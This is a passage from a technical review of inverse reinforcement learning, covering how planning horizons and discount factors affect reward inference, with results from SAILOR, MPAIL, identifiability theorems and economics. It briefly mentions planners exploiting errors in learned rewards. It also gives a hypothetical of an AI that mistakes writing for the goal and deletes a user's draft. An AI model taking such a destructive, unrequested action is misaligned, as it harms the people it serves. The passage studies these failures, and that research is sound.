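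A finite $H$ also prevents a failure that can stop maximum-entropy IRL from training. Its model includes routes with loops, and there are more long routes than short ones. Suppose every junction has three exits and every segment has reward $r$. Each further step then multiplies the number of routes by 3 and the weight of each route by $e^r$. If $3e^r$ is above 1, which means $r$ is above about $-1.1$, the total weight of the routes grows without limit and the model predicts a traveller who never arrives. Barnes and colleagues saw spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and proved that the loss becomes infinite past a threshold of this kind. RHIP avoids the problem because its traveller heads straight for the destination after $H$ steps.

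The study provides more evidence about fidelity than about generalization. The researchers split trips by date, so the same roads appear in training and validation, and a reward for each segment can capture which roads are popular but not why. Some of these rewards correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which is useful only there. When the researchers tested regional models in other regions, accuracy ranged from slightly better than the local model's to 9.1% worse, with the largest drop for a model trained in Barcelona and used in Syracuse, New York.

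### Searching a few steps ahead at run time

RHIP's limited horizon reduces computation during training. Robots have to act in real time, so the length of the planning horizon also matters while they are moving. Recent systems keep this horizon short by adding a learned estimate of the value beyond the last planned step. The reward then doesn't have to account for everything beyond the horizon, whereas in both methods called RHIRL it does.

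SAILOR, a system from Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, starts with a copying policy and searches for corrections to it. The policy proposes the next eight actions. A planner samples changes to this proposal, uses a learned world model to predict the resulting states $z$, and scores each changed plan by

$$\sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^h\,\mathrm{RM}(z_{t+h}) + \gamma^k\,V(z_{t+k}), \qquad k = 8.$$

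The reward model RM learns to score the expert's states above the learner's, and $V$ estimates the reward still to come. The robot takes the first action of the corrected plan, then replans. The system also occasionally trains the copying policy on its own corrected actions so that it doesn't have to find the same corrections again.

Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door and hanging up a tool. It succeeded more often than a policy trained to copy the same demonstrations, however many there were. Giving the copying policy five to ten times as many demonstrations didn't close the gap, and its performance often levelled off after about 100. But only SAILOR could practise in the simulator. A fairer comparison is with a method that also learned a reward and practised but had no world model. That method still did worse than SAILOR, even when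 given five times as much practice.

A planner that searches harder may find plans that exploit mistakes in the learned reward. SAILOR normally samples 256 plans at a time, and Jain and colleagues found no loss of performance with eight times as many. They kept the lookahead at eight steps, so this doesn't show how a longer one would affect performance.

In driving, engineers often learn a cost first and then give it to a separate model predictive (receding-horizon) controller. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, call this the dominant approach to planning from demonstrations in complex continuous tasks. For example, a 2022 system by Keuntaek Lee and colleagues learns lane-keeping costs. Xu, Gao and Hsu point out that the system needs a known model of the car's dynamics and error-free demonstrations.

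Han, Bao and colleagues instead built MPAIL, the predecessor of MPAIL2, which trains the cost with the planner that will use it. They tested it on a small real car that had to follow a track after a single demonstration, and compared it with GAIL's policy and with a planner that used GAIL's learned reward and values. For each method, the table gives the car's distance from the demonstrated path and its speed over the five best laps.

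| Method | Mean error (m) | Largest error (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | 0.56 | 1.29 | 0.37 |
| GAIL's reward with a planner | 0.37 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| MPAIL | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The first two rows differ only in how the car used what it had learned, so planning reduced the average error by about a third without any change to the reward. MPAIL's further improvement is harder to attribute because MPAIL both used a different reward formula and trained the reward with the planner.

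In simulation, MPAIL planned at most 3 metres ahead but could reach goals up to 15 times as far away. The expert had always started within a metre of the same point, but when the researchers placed cars at random in a square 40 metres wide, MPAIL reached the goal from many more places than GAIL's policy did. With such a short range, it could do this only because the learned cost and values still guided it towards the goal in places the expert had never visited.

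This kind of planner can use a reward learned from human preferences instead of demonstrations. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) describes how to fit a controller's objective to people's choices between pairs of trajectories, which turns the problem into ordinary classification. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) also starts from preferences. Its planner samples action sequences in a learned world model and picks the one with the highest total reward. That total includes no estimate of value beyond the last step, so the reward has to provide all the guidance.

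The accuracy of a learned world model limits how far ahead it is worth planning. In MPAIL2, Han and colleagues found that predicted rewards became less reliable the further ahead the robot planned. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that planners with less accurate models do best with shorter horizons.

MPAIL2's planner also helped when the task changed. The researchers trained a robot arm to push a block in one direction, then in the opposite direction. On the second task, it reached 90% success after 20 minutes, while a system trained from scratch took 50 minutes to reach 88%. Without the planner, the system did worse if it had trained on the first task, reaching 14% success compared with 53% from scratch.

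Early in training, while the learned reward was still changing quickly, the robot succeeded about 30 percentage points more often with the planner than with the policy alone. Once the reward settled, the policy alone did better. By then, the policy had learned from the planner's actions, while the planner was still averaging many sampled plans, and the average was often worse than the best plan.

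## Can the demonstrator's horizon be learned from behaviour?

The methods described so far need a horizon before they can learn a reward. Designers set it by hand or by cross-validation, which picks the horizon that predicts best, whether or not the demonstrator plans that far ahead. A learner could instead infer the horizon together with the reward. This fails if the learner watches one demonstrator in one environment and allows any reward, because every horizon then fits the behaviour equally well. To learn the horizon, it needs known payoffs, a restricted reward, or more environments or demonstrators.

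### Every discount factor fits

An appendix to the paper by Yao and colleagues contains a formula that makes the problem concrete. Suppose the reward $r(s')$ depends only on the state the agent enters, and the demonstrator has discount factor $\gamma_0$ and optimal values $V^*$. A learner that assumes a different discount factor $\hat\gamma$ can explain the same behaviour with the reward

$$r'(s') = r(s') + (\gamma_0 - \hat\gamma)\,V^*(s').$$

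The value of a move is the expected total of $r'(s') + \hat\gamma V^*(s')$, which equals $r(s') + \gamma_0 V^*(s')$. Every move therefore keeps the value it had for the demonstrator.

The table applies the formula to the ring of eight cells, with $\gamma_0 = 0.9$. The middle columns give the reward for entering a cell at each distance from the goal. The last column shows what a planner with that reward and discount factor does in cell 2 once the wall between cells 1 and 2 is in place.

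| Assumed $\hat\gamma$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | With the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | stays |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.324 | 0.292 | stays |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | goes round |
| 0.99 | 1 | −0.09 | −0.081 | −0.073 | −0.066 | goes round |

On the open ring, the four rows are indistinguishable. Even a noisy demonstrator's mistakes fit all four, because the Boltzmann formula depends only on the values of the moves.

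The wall partly breaks the tie, because a demonstrator who goes round it can't have a discount factor of 0 or 0.5 with the rewards in those rows. The best move is still the same in the last two rows, but going round at once is better than walking into the wall first by 0.059 at $\hat\gamma = 0.9$ and by 0.087 at 0.99. A learner that knew the noise level could tell the two rows apart by counting how often the demonstrator walked into the wall, though it would need many observations.

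Known payoffs make the problem much easier. In the earlier choice between 5 now and 100 on the fifth step, someone who waits for the 100 must have a discount factor above 0.47, or a lookahead of at least five steps. A series of such choices with different delays would narrow the range. But this works only if 100 is worth 20 times as much to the person as 5, which is an assumption about the reward.

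### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Planners can differ in many ways besides their horizon. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat the general case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so a person's planner includes all of their foresight, biases and mistakes. The learner knows the person's policy perfectly and has to split it into a planner and a reward.

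Without further assumptions, any reward can explain the observed policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever policy an assistant follows without knowing the reward, there is some reward under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and reward.

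One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and describe three explanations that are nearly as short as any can be:

- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that looks only at the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the observed action and 0 for every other
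- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for the observed action and 0 for every other

They argue that any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also give a way to compute it, by running the planner on the reward. The shortest explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three explanations consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to this minimum. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so comparing explanations by simplicity can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal from someone who wants the opposite and always chooses badly.

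This proves that the bad explanations are about as simple as the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the right explanation is more complicated. They point out that a full account of human bias would contain a lot of detail, that people often disagree about what is rational, and that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple account without success. If the conjecture is wrong, the right explanation is still only about as simple as the bad ones. How simple an explanation is also depends on the programming language, and the argument assumes one in which the extra lines are few.

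The result doesn't rule out learning a horizon, because it allows every conceivable planner. Considering only planners that maximise reward over some number of steps excludes the first and third explanations. The second remains, since it is a planner with $h = 1$ and a reward that copies the policy. Excluding it requires restricting the possible rewards, for example to weighted sums of a few road features. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because observation alone can't justify them.

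### Demonstrators whose discount factors are known

Suppose two demonstrators share a reward and an environment but have different discount factors, both known to the learner. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that their two policies can together determine the reward up to a constant, because reward shaping that leaves the policy unchanged at one discount factor changes it at the other.

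*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a condition that a computer can check. The actions' outcomes must differ enough that only a constant function of the state has the same expected value after every action. The open ring narrowly fails this condition. A second Boltzmann demonstrator with a different known discount factor reduces the ring's seven free numbers to one, and adding an option to stand still would remove the last one.

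To recover the first demonstrator's values, the learner has to divide a quantity estimated from the two policies by $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2$, so errors in that quantity grow more when the demonstrators' discount factors are close. The division multiplies any error by 2.5 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and by 100 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

A single demonstrator with a deadline can provide similar information. With one step left, the demonstrator considers only the next reward and the final payoff, and each additional step adds one more reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives conditions under which the resulting changes in behaviour determine the reward up to a constant, if the reward function stays the same over time and the learner knows the final payoff. For example, a deadline of $d+1$ steps is enough if actions have deterministic outcomes, the agent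 can stay in its starting state, and it can reach every state from there within $d$ steps. A receding-horizon controller that ignores the deadline shows no such changes.

Some parts of a reward cannot be learned from behaviour, however many demonstrators there are. If a driver likes sunny days, their choice of route won't show it, because no route changes the weather. The second paper proves that the full reward cannot be recovered if the environment includes any variable like this, which the demonstrator cannot affect. The learner may not need the full reward, though. In a simulated grid with changing wind, demonstrations under four different wind patterns left the reward undetermined but were enough to find the best policy under a new pattern.

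The same paper also shows that observing demonstrators with two known discount factors is enough to predict behaviour at any third, if the environment has an action, such as doing nothing, that can swap places with any other action in a sequence without affecting the outcome.

All of these results use the horizon to find the reward. A learner that does not know the discount factors can't apply them directly.

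### What economists assume

Economists have worked on this problem for decades because they want to predict how people will respond to a new tax or benefit. Their usual model, dynamic discrete choice, closely resembles maximum-entropy IRL. Their model adds a random shock to each option's value, and with the standard distribution of shocks, choices follow the Boltzmann formula.

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows what such data cannot determine. Once an analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future rewards of one reference option, exactly one set of rewards for the other options fits the data. Since this holds for any discount factor, the data can't be used to choose between discount factors. In particular, as Charles Manski had pointed out, a person who plans ahead is indistinguishable from one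 who does not plan at all. Analysts therefore often assume a value such as 0.95.

Other researchers look for a change that affects a person's future but not the immediate reward. Someone who collects points at a petrol station gets the same fuel from a purchase whether the next free gift is one purchase away or ten. If the person buys more often as the gift gets closer, the future gift must be the reason. Similarly, in one set of data on drug purchases under the American Medicare programme, patients paid 25% of additional costs until their yearly spending reached \$2,510, and then 100% until it reached \$5,726. A patient who looks ahead will cut back before reaching \$2,510, while one who does not will cut back only after crossing it.

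Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, examine how much this kind of evidence proves. Suppose option $k$ has the same immediate reward in two states, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and set the reward of the reference option $K$ to zero. The discount factor must then satisfy

$$\ln\frac{p_k(x_1)}{p_K(x_1)} - \ln\frac{p_k(x_2)}{p_K(x_2)} = \gamma\, d\,(I-\gamma P_K)^{-1} m.$$

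The left side measures how much more the person favours $k$ in the first state than in the second. On the right, $d$ describes how the effect of choosing $k$ rather than $K$ on the next state differs between those two states. $P_K$ contains the transition probabilities under option $K$, and $m$ lists $-\ln p_K(s)$ for every state. The analyst can estimate everything except $\gamma$ from the data.

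The equation may have more than one solution. In an example with three states and two options, the left side is 0.04, and both $\gamma = 0.34$ and $\gamma = 0.95$ fit. The difference in prospects is about 0.12 at the lower value and about 0.04 at the higher one, so multiplying it by $\gamma$ gives about 0.04 in both cases. Abbring and Daljord prove that, away from 1, only finitely many discount factors can fit. Only one fits in some problems, such as those where one option ends the decision for good. A second pair of states with equal rewards adds another equation that the true discount factor must also satisfy.

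A learner with GPS records could use the same idea by comparing junctions where a turn has the same immediate reward but leads to different roads later. Its reward class would have to include that equality, for example by giving all left turns the same weight. The learner would also need the right model of the noise. Abbring and Daljord cite a finding that if the noise can have any distribution, every discount factor between 0 and 1 fits the data again.

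### Several experts with unknown horizons

Yao and colleagues drop the assumption that the learner knows the discount factors. They still assume that several experts share a reward. In their example, doctors take patients off ventilators at different speeds because some give more weight to the near future. The learner has to find one reward for the group and a discount factor for each expert.

For expert $i$, maximum-entropy IRL requires that in every state and for every action

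$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_i(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s') + \gamma_i V_i(s')\right] - V_i(s).$$

Once the learner fixes every $\gamma_i$, these equations are linear in the unknown rewards and values and can be written as $\Phi x = b$, where $x$ contains the unknowns. Proposition 2 of the paper then applies a standard test based on rank, the number of linearly independent columns. If adding $b$ to $\Phi$ as an extra column raises the rank, no reward fits and the assumed discount factors must be wrong. If the rank stays the same and is one less than the number of unknowns, exactly one reward fits, up to a constant.

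That one reward may still be false. The formula at the start shows that every assumed discount factor has a solution, even though, with 100 states and four actions, a single expert gives 400 equations in only 200 unknowns. A second expert adds 400 equations and only 100 unknowns. More importantly, the adjustment to the reward that hides a wrong discount factor for one expert must also work for the other, whose values are different.

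Yao and colleagues tested this in three small domains, using the experts' exact policies. In the "toy" domain, an agent can try for a reward of 10 straight away, or first try for a smaller reward of 6 or 7 and collect the 10 afterwards. In the second, it chooses between a small reward nearby and a large one far away, and in the third, it can reach a reward by walking along a cliff. With three experts, they tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, about a million in all, and only the true combination fitted in each domain.

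With two experts in the toy domain, the researchers found a reward that fitted every pair of different discount factors they tried. This is probably because only one of the domain's four states offers a real choice, so the second expert adds little. They then used these rewards to plan in 100 random variations of the domain, with new transition probabilities and discount factors. Although all the rewards explained both experts perfectly, about 40% had an error above 0.5, meaning their policies lost more than half of the achievable value on average.

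### Two algorithms and what they recovered

The search for the right combination needs a score, and the obvious scores fail. One is the sum, over all experts, of LP-IRL's margins between the demonstrated actions and the alternatives. If the learner also searches over discount factors, it may maximise this sum by treating different experts as the same. In the toy domain, it chose discount factors of 0, 1 and 1 for three experts who behaved differently. Two experts with the same reward and discount factor have the same best actions, so this solution could explain the differences between the two experts assigned a discount factor of 1 only as ties. The learned reward left out the two smaller prizes, and using it in new variations lost 21% of the achievable value.

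Maximum likelihood fails for another reason. In the version Yao and colleagues consider, the log-probability of a choice at step $t$ has weight $\gamma_i^t$, where $\gamma_i$ is the discount factor the learner is trying to find. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the learner can raise its score by lowering $\gamma_i$, which gives later choices less weight. (The appendix gives this effect the opposite sign, but the argument holds in either direction.) A likelihood that weights all choices equally, like the one in tree-search RHIRL, does not have this flaw. With unlimited data, the true policies then score best, although any other reward and discount factors that produce the same policies score just as well.

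The first of the two new algorithms, MPLP-IRL, finds the states in which a reward could make each expert's action strictly better than the alternatives. It then maximises the smallest margin in those states, which makes it less likely to merge experts. The second, MPMCE-IRL, is based on maximum-entropy IRL. For each set of discount factors, it searches for a reward that makes the learner encounter each state feature as often as the expert does, with later encounters discounted. It rejects sets for which the mismatch is too large and selects the remaining set with the most random policies. Both algorithms use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose what to try next. In the toy domain, they needed at most 100 trials, while a full search would take a million.

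The table compares the true and learned discount factors. The experts for MPLP-IRL always take the best action, so each expert's behaviour is consistent with a range of discount factors, even when the reward is known.

| Domain | True ranges | MPLP-IRL | True values | MPMCE-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0–0.43, 0.43–0.87, 0.87–1 | 0, 0.35, 1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
| Near or far reward | 0–0.2, 0.2–0.68, 0.87–1 | 0.38, 0.74, 1 | 0, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 |
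| Cliff | 0.06–0.28, 0.28–0.52, 0.52–0.95 | 0.04, 0.44, 0.84 | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

(The paper also gives 0.1 for the first of the true values in the second row.)

Both algorithms ranked the experts correctly in every domain but often misestimated their discount factors. MPMCE-IRL overestimated eight of the nine discount factors and underestimated none. The likely cause is its scoring rule. The algorithm accepts small mismatches, so more combinations pass than under an exact test, and it selects the one with the highest total randomness. That total grows with the discount factor because later steps count for more.

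The rewards usually transferred well despite these errors, with an average loss in new variations of 4% or less in five of the six cases. The exception was MPMCE-IRL in the toy domain, which lost 21% because it learned the wrong reward for the starting state. A learner can therefore identify who is more patient, and often what the group wants, without estimating anyone's discount factor accurately.

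The approach depends on the experts wanting the same thing. If one doctor waits longer than another before removing a ventilator, this may reflect more concern for the distant future or more fear of a failed attempt. In the model, only the discount factor can account for the difference. Yao and colleagues leave to future work the case where both rewards and horizons vary.

### Inferring how far someone searches

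A discount factor describes how much a person cares about the future, while a limited lookahead may describe how much of the future they manage to work out. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, try to infer the lookahead. They imagine an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star in a maze where both are easy to find. In another maze, the orange star is no further away, but finding the path to it takes a deeper search, and the agent goes to the blue one instead. The Boltzmann model can't explain the change, because the values of the two options have not changed.

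Their model gives agent $i$ a budget $b$ for each decision, drawn from a distribution $p_i(b)$ that the learner has to infer:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\,\pi(a \mid s;\, R, b).$$

In the maze, $b$ is the number of steps the agent searches before it estimates the value of the state it has reached. The learner fits the rewards and the budget distributions together by maximum likelihood. This takes little more computation than assuming a single depth, because a search to 20 steps passes through all the shallower depths.

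Jacob and colleagues generated data from five simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps in mazes with five exits. The model recovered the budgets almost perfectly. It also predicted 44% of the agents' actions in new states, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted noise level and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps. The Boltzmann model's noise levels did not differ significantly between the agents, so it could not rank them by depth.

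These conditions were ideal because the learner had only five rewards to infer, one for each exit, and knew the form of the rule the agents used to estimate value at the end of a search. If it had had to infer a separate reward for every cell, it could have explained a shallow search by a reward that favoured nearby cells. The researchers call the experiment pedagogical and use it to check that the method can work at all.

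They also applied the model to people. One dataset came from 948 games in which a speaker describes a colour so that a listener can pick it out. Here the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about what the other player will think. In chess, it is the running time of a tree search. The model predicted behaviour at least as well as Boltzmann models in the maze, the colour game and chess. The inferred budgets were also correlated with measures of player skill, partner skill and task difficulty, which suggests that they capture something real about how people think. However, they do not directly measure how many moves ahead a person looks, since a longer tree search may consider more alternatives instead of looking further ahead. Chess avoids much of the ambiguity, because the learner can assume that both players want to win.

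Psychologists have also modelled planning with limited resources, including van Opheusden and colleagues (2023). Jacob and colleagues think these models can't be applied widely because they rely on strong assumptions about how people plan. But their own model still needs a specific search procedure for each task, and the budgets it infers are meaningful only within that procedure.

Kim and colleagues' results with an adaptive mixture of lookaheads suggest that a person may not have a single horizon. Abbring and Daljord cite a 2002 review which found that estimated discount factors varied substantially between populations and kinds of choice, and that people's choices often do not fit any constant discount factor. For example, someone may prefer \$50 today to \$60 tomorrow, but \$60 in 31 days to \$50 in 30. A constant discount factor would rank the two payments the same way in both cases,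 because they are one day apart in both.

With this pattern, called present bias, the learner has to infer more than one number about patience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that earlier work on which rewards IRL can identify had assumed a constant discount factor. A few IRL algorithms allow for present bias, but their designers had not formally worked out what the algorithms can identify. Economists are studying whether discounting itself can be identified from behaviour, as in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

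## What goes wrong when the learner assumes the wrong horizon?

Suppose a person can take a reward of 1 on the first step or wait for a reward of $L$ on the fourth. If their discount factor is $\gamma$, they value the later reward at $\gamma^3 L$. A learner that knows the earlier reward is 1 can estimate $L$ from the person's choice, but the estimate depends on the discount factor it assumes.

A person with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $L = 4$ takes the near reward, because the far one is worth only $4/8$. A learner that assumes $\hat\gamma = 0.95$ infers that $0.857L < 1$, so $L$ is below 1.17. The error reverses when a person with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 2$ waits because the far reward is worth 1.71, and a learner that assumes $\hat\gamma = 0.5$ infers that $L$ is above 8. The learner undervalues distant goals when it overestimates a person's foresight and greatly overvalues them when it underestimates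 that foresight.

Watching more choices does not correct either mistake. If the person chooses with Boltzmann noise and the learner knows the noise level, many repeated choices reveal the value of waiting exactly. The learner then estimates

$$\hat L = L\left(\frac{\gamma_0}{\hat\gamma}\right)^3,$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the person's own discount factor. This gives 0.58 in the first case and 13.7 in the second. The first learner now believes that the person would prefer the near reward even if both were available at once. The second, acting on the person's behalf, would turn down an immediate reward of 10 for one that is worth 2.

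Both learners still predict the original choice correctly, because they plan with the same wrong discount factor they used to learn. Their predictions fail when the delay changes. If a new road brings the far reward forward to the second step, the first person waits for it, since its discounted value is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. The learner values it at $0.95 \times 0.58 = 0.55$ and predicts that the person will take the near reward. If roadworks push the far reward back to the sixth step, the second person still waits, since its discounted value is 1.55. The learner values it at 0.43 and predicts that the person will give up.

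The error also grows with the delay before the reward. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.94 when the true one is 0.95 overestimates $L$ by 3% if the reward is three steps away, but by a factor of 2.9 if it is 100 steps away.

### When means look like ends

A fixed lookahead causes a different mistake. If the learner assumes $h = 2$ and the person passes up the near reward to head for the far one, no value of $L$ can explain the choice, because $L$ arrives after the two steps the learner counts.

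The learner's conclusion then depends on its reward class. If only the two prizes can have reward, it must attribute the choice to noise. If the roads on the way can also have reward, it can explain the choice by assigning the first two roads a total of more than 1, which mistakes a means of reaching the prize for an end in itself.

This does no harm as long as those roads still lead to the far reward, because the learner follows them and reaches it. MacGlashan and Littman's navigation learner with $h = 6$ reached the goal this way. But if the last road closes, the person takes the near reward, while the learner still drives down the first two roads. If a shortcut opens, the person uses it, but the learner may prefer the old roads because it has assigned them value of their own.

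*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives an example outside driving. People write papers to submit them. An AI system that mistook the writing for the goal might delete a draft so that the person could have the "joy" of writing it again.

The learner can also assume too long a horizon. A person who looks only two steps ahead takes the near reward whatever $L$ is, so the choice carries no information about $L$. A learner that assumes a lookahead of four steps or more, without discounting, will still infer that $L$ is below 1.

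### How close does the assumed discount factor have to be?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a model of a person has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies the same problem with unlimited data, so the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. The learner picks any reward that would produce this policy under its model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate call the model robust to an error if every reward the learner could pick has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

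If the learner's discount factor differs from the demonstrator's, the learner has no guarantee of finding a reward with the right optimal policies. This result, Theorem 3.7, holds for every model of behaviour that shaping leaves unchanged, including optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy demonstrators. It requires only that the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. A wrong noise level, by contrast, is harmless for a Boltzmann learner, because it only rescales the reward and the learned reward still ranks all policies in the right order.

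*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a discount factor close to the true one does not guarantee similar policies. Skalse and Abate had earlier expected that it would lead to similar policies, but left the analysis for later. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite ways. They object to Hong and colleagues' direct comparison of reward values because it treats a tiny reward and its exact opposite as close, although the two lead to opposite behaviour. By Theorem 4, if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true reward. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so in the worst case the learned reward is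 no closer to the truth than an arbitrary one.

The proof uses the fact that shaping built for one discount factor does not cancel at another, as with the potential on cell 4 of the ring. If a learner assumes $\gamma_1$ and gives a state a potential of $x$, then for a planner with $\gamma_2$ the value of a detour through that state changes by $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)x$. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the change is $0.01x$, but $x$ can be any number. At $x = 1{,}000$ the detour's value rises by 10, which outweighs rewards of around 1.

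The theorem therefore depends on allowing some very odd rewards. A driver would have to gain 950 on entering a road and lose 1,000 on leaving it. If no potential could exceed 10, the same error in the discount factor would change the value of the detour by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and that a restricted reward class might avoid the problem if it still contains the true reward. In the near-or-far choice, where $L$ is the only unknown, the same error changes the estimate by 3%.

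In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward to a single transition would work, arguing that the discount factor then does not affect which policies are optimal. This is true when actions have certain outcomes, since the best plan is to reach the reward as soon as possible, but it can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose a risky road leads to the reward half the time and otherwise to a dead end, while a safe road always gets there three steps later. To a person with $\gamma = 0.5$, the risky road is worth 0.5 of the reward and the safe one only 0.125, so they take the risky road. A person with $\gamma = 0.95$ takes the safe one.

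### Short-sighted demonstrators in simulation

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how much a wrong horizon usually matters, which worst cases do not show. It used simulated people because nobody knows the true reward of real ones. The simulated people had various biases, including two kinds of short-sightedness: a low discount factor and a fixed limit of $h$ steps. The learner then calculated the probability of each candidate reward given the behaviour. The simplest tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 candidate rewards.

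A learner that ignored the bias and assumed noisy but otherwise rational planning did very badly. In some cases it would have done better to keep its initial beliefs. In one example, a small grid has two rewards, and a person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the nearer one and walks to it. The learner assumes the person considered both, and concludes that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the other.

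A learner with the right model of the bias sometimes learned more from a short-sighted person than from a far-sighted one. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge between two others while trying to keep up its speed. The driver replanned at every step with a horizon of 3, 5 or 7 steps, and the learner knew which. The table shows how well the learner inferred the driver's reward. The log loss is lower when the learner gives the true reward a higher probability, and a learner that ignored the behaviour would score 1.386. The other two columns are for a second method, which looks for the single reward that fits best. One column compares its reward weights with the true ones (1 is a perfect match), and the other gives the return from driving according to the inferred weights (1 is the best possible).

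| Driver's horizon | Log loss | Similarity of weights | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged in much the same way under all four candidate rewards, so the learner learned almost nothing. With a shorter horizon, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake while the others merged, so the learner could tell them apart.

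The similarity scores are somewhat inflated because Chan and colleagues started the second method from the true weights to keep it from getting stuck. At a horizon of 7, weights that were mostly wrong still gave 86% of the best return, so in this task the learner could drive fairly well without correctly inferring what the driver wanted.

A learner with an approximately right model of the bias usually did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This held when the learner knew the type of bias but not its strength, and when it mistook a limit on steps for a low discount factor or the reverse. These results are much more encouraging than the theorems, but the learner had only a few candidate rewards to choose from, and none contained the large, nearly cancelling terms that the worst cases rely on.

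A learner can also have the right horizon but the wrong model of how the demonstrator uses it. For example, one of Jin and colleagues' learners treated constant replanning as a single long plan.

### People who do not stick to their plans

A person with present bias may abandon a plan halfway through. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* illustrates this with a gym membership. Joining has a reward of -1, exercising has a reward of -16, and the benefits on the following step have a reward of 30. The person weights the current step by 1, the next by 1/2 and the one after by 1/3, which is called hyperbolic discounting.

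Before joining, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, which is better than going home for 0. After joining, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is now better. Planners with the same reward act differently depending on how they deal with this change of mind. A "naive" planner does not foresee it, so they join and then go home. A "sophisticated" planner foresees it and never joins, and a "resolute" one joins and exercises as planned.

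A learner that assumes a constant discount factor can't explain the naive person as someone who wants to be fit. The person bought a membership and then went home. If going home is worth 0, the learner has to conclude that buying a membership costs nothing, which again assigns value to a means.

A receding-horizon controller is naive in the same sense, because it plans without taking into account that it will soon plan again. The paper's definition of discounting also covers this case, with a weight of 1 for every step up to the horizon and 0 afterwards.

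Even a learner that knows the person's weights exactly may be unable to predict what the person would do with different weights, for example if they planned further ahead. The paper's Theorem 9 covers environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps and the person has some control over where they go. In these environments, if the two sets of weights differ in how much the second step counts relative to the first, then for every reward there is another that explains the observed behaviour equally well but leads to different behaviour under the new weights.

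This applies when someone weights the next three steps equally and the learner must predict what they would do with a discount factor of 0.95. It does not apply to a comparison between lookaheads of three and five steps, because both give the second step the same weight as the first. For that case, Theorem 8 shows only that the problem arises in at least one environment, not necessarily in most. Neither theorem restricts the reward. The paper leaves open what happens when the learner starts with the wrong weights.

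A learner that considers fewer rewards can try to infer the bias and the preference together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for a simulated person choosing where to eat. In one episode, the person takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If the person is naive, they must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, because they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the shop. In another episode, the person takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop, as a sophisticated planner might.

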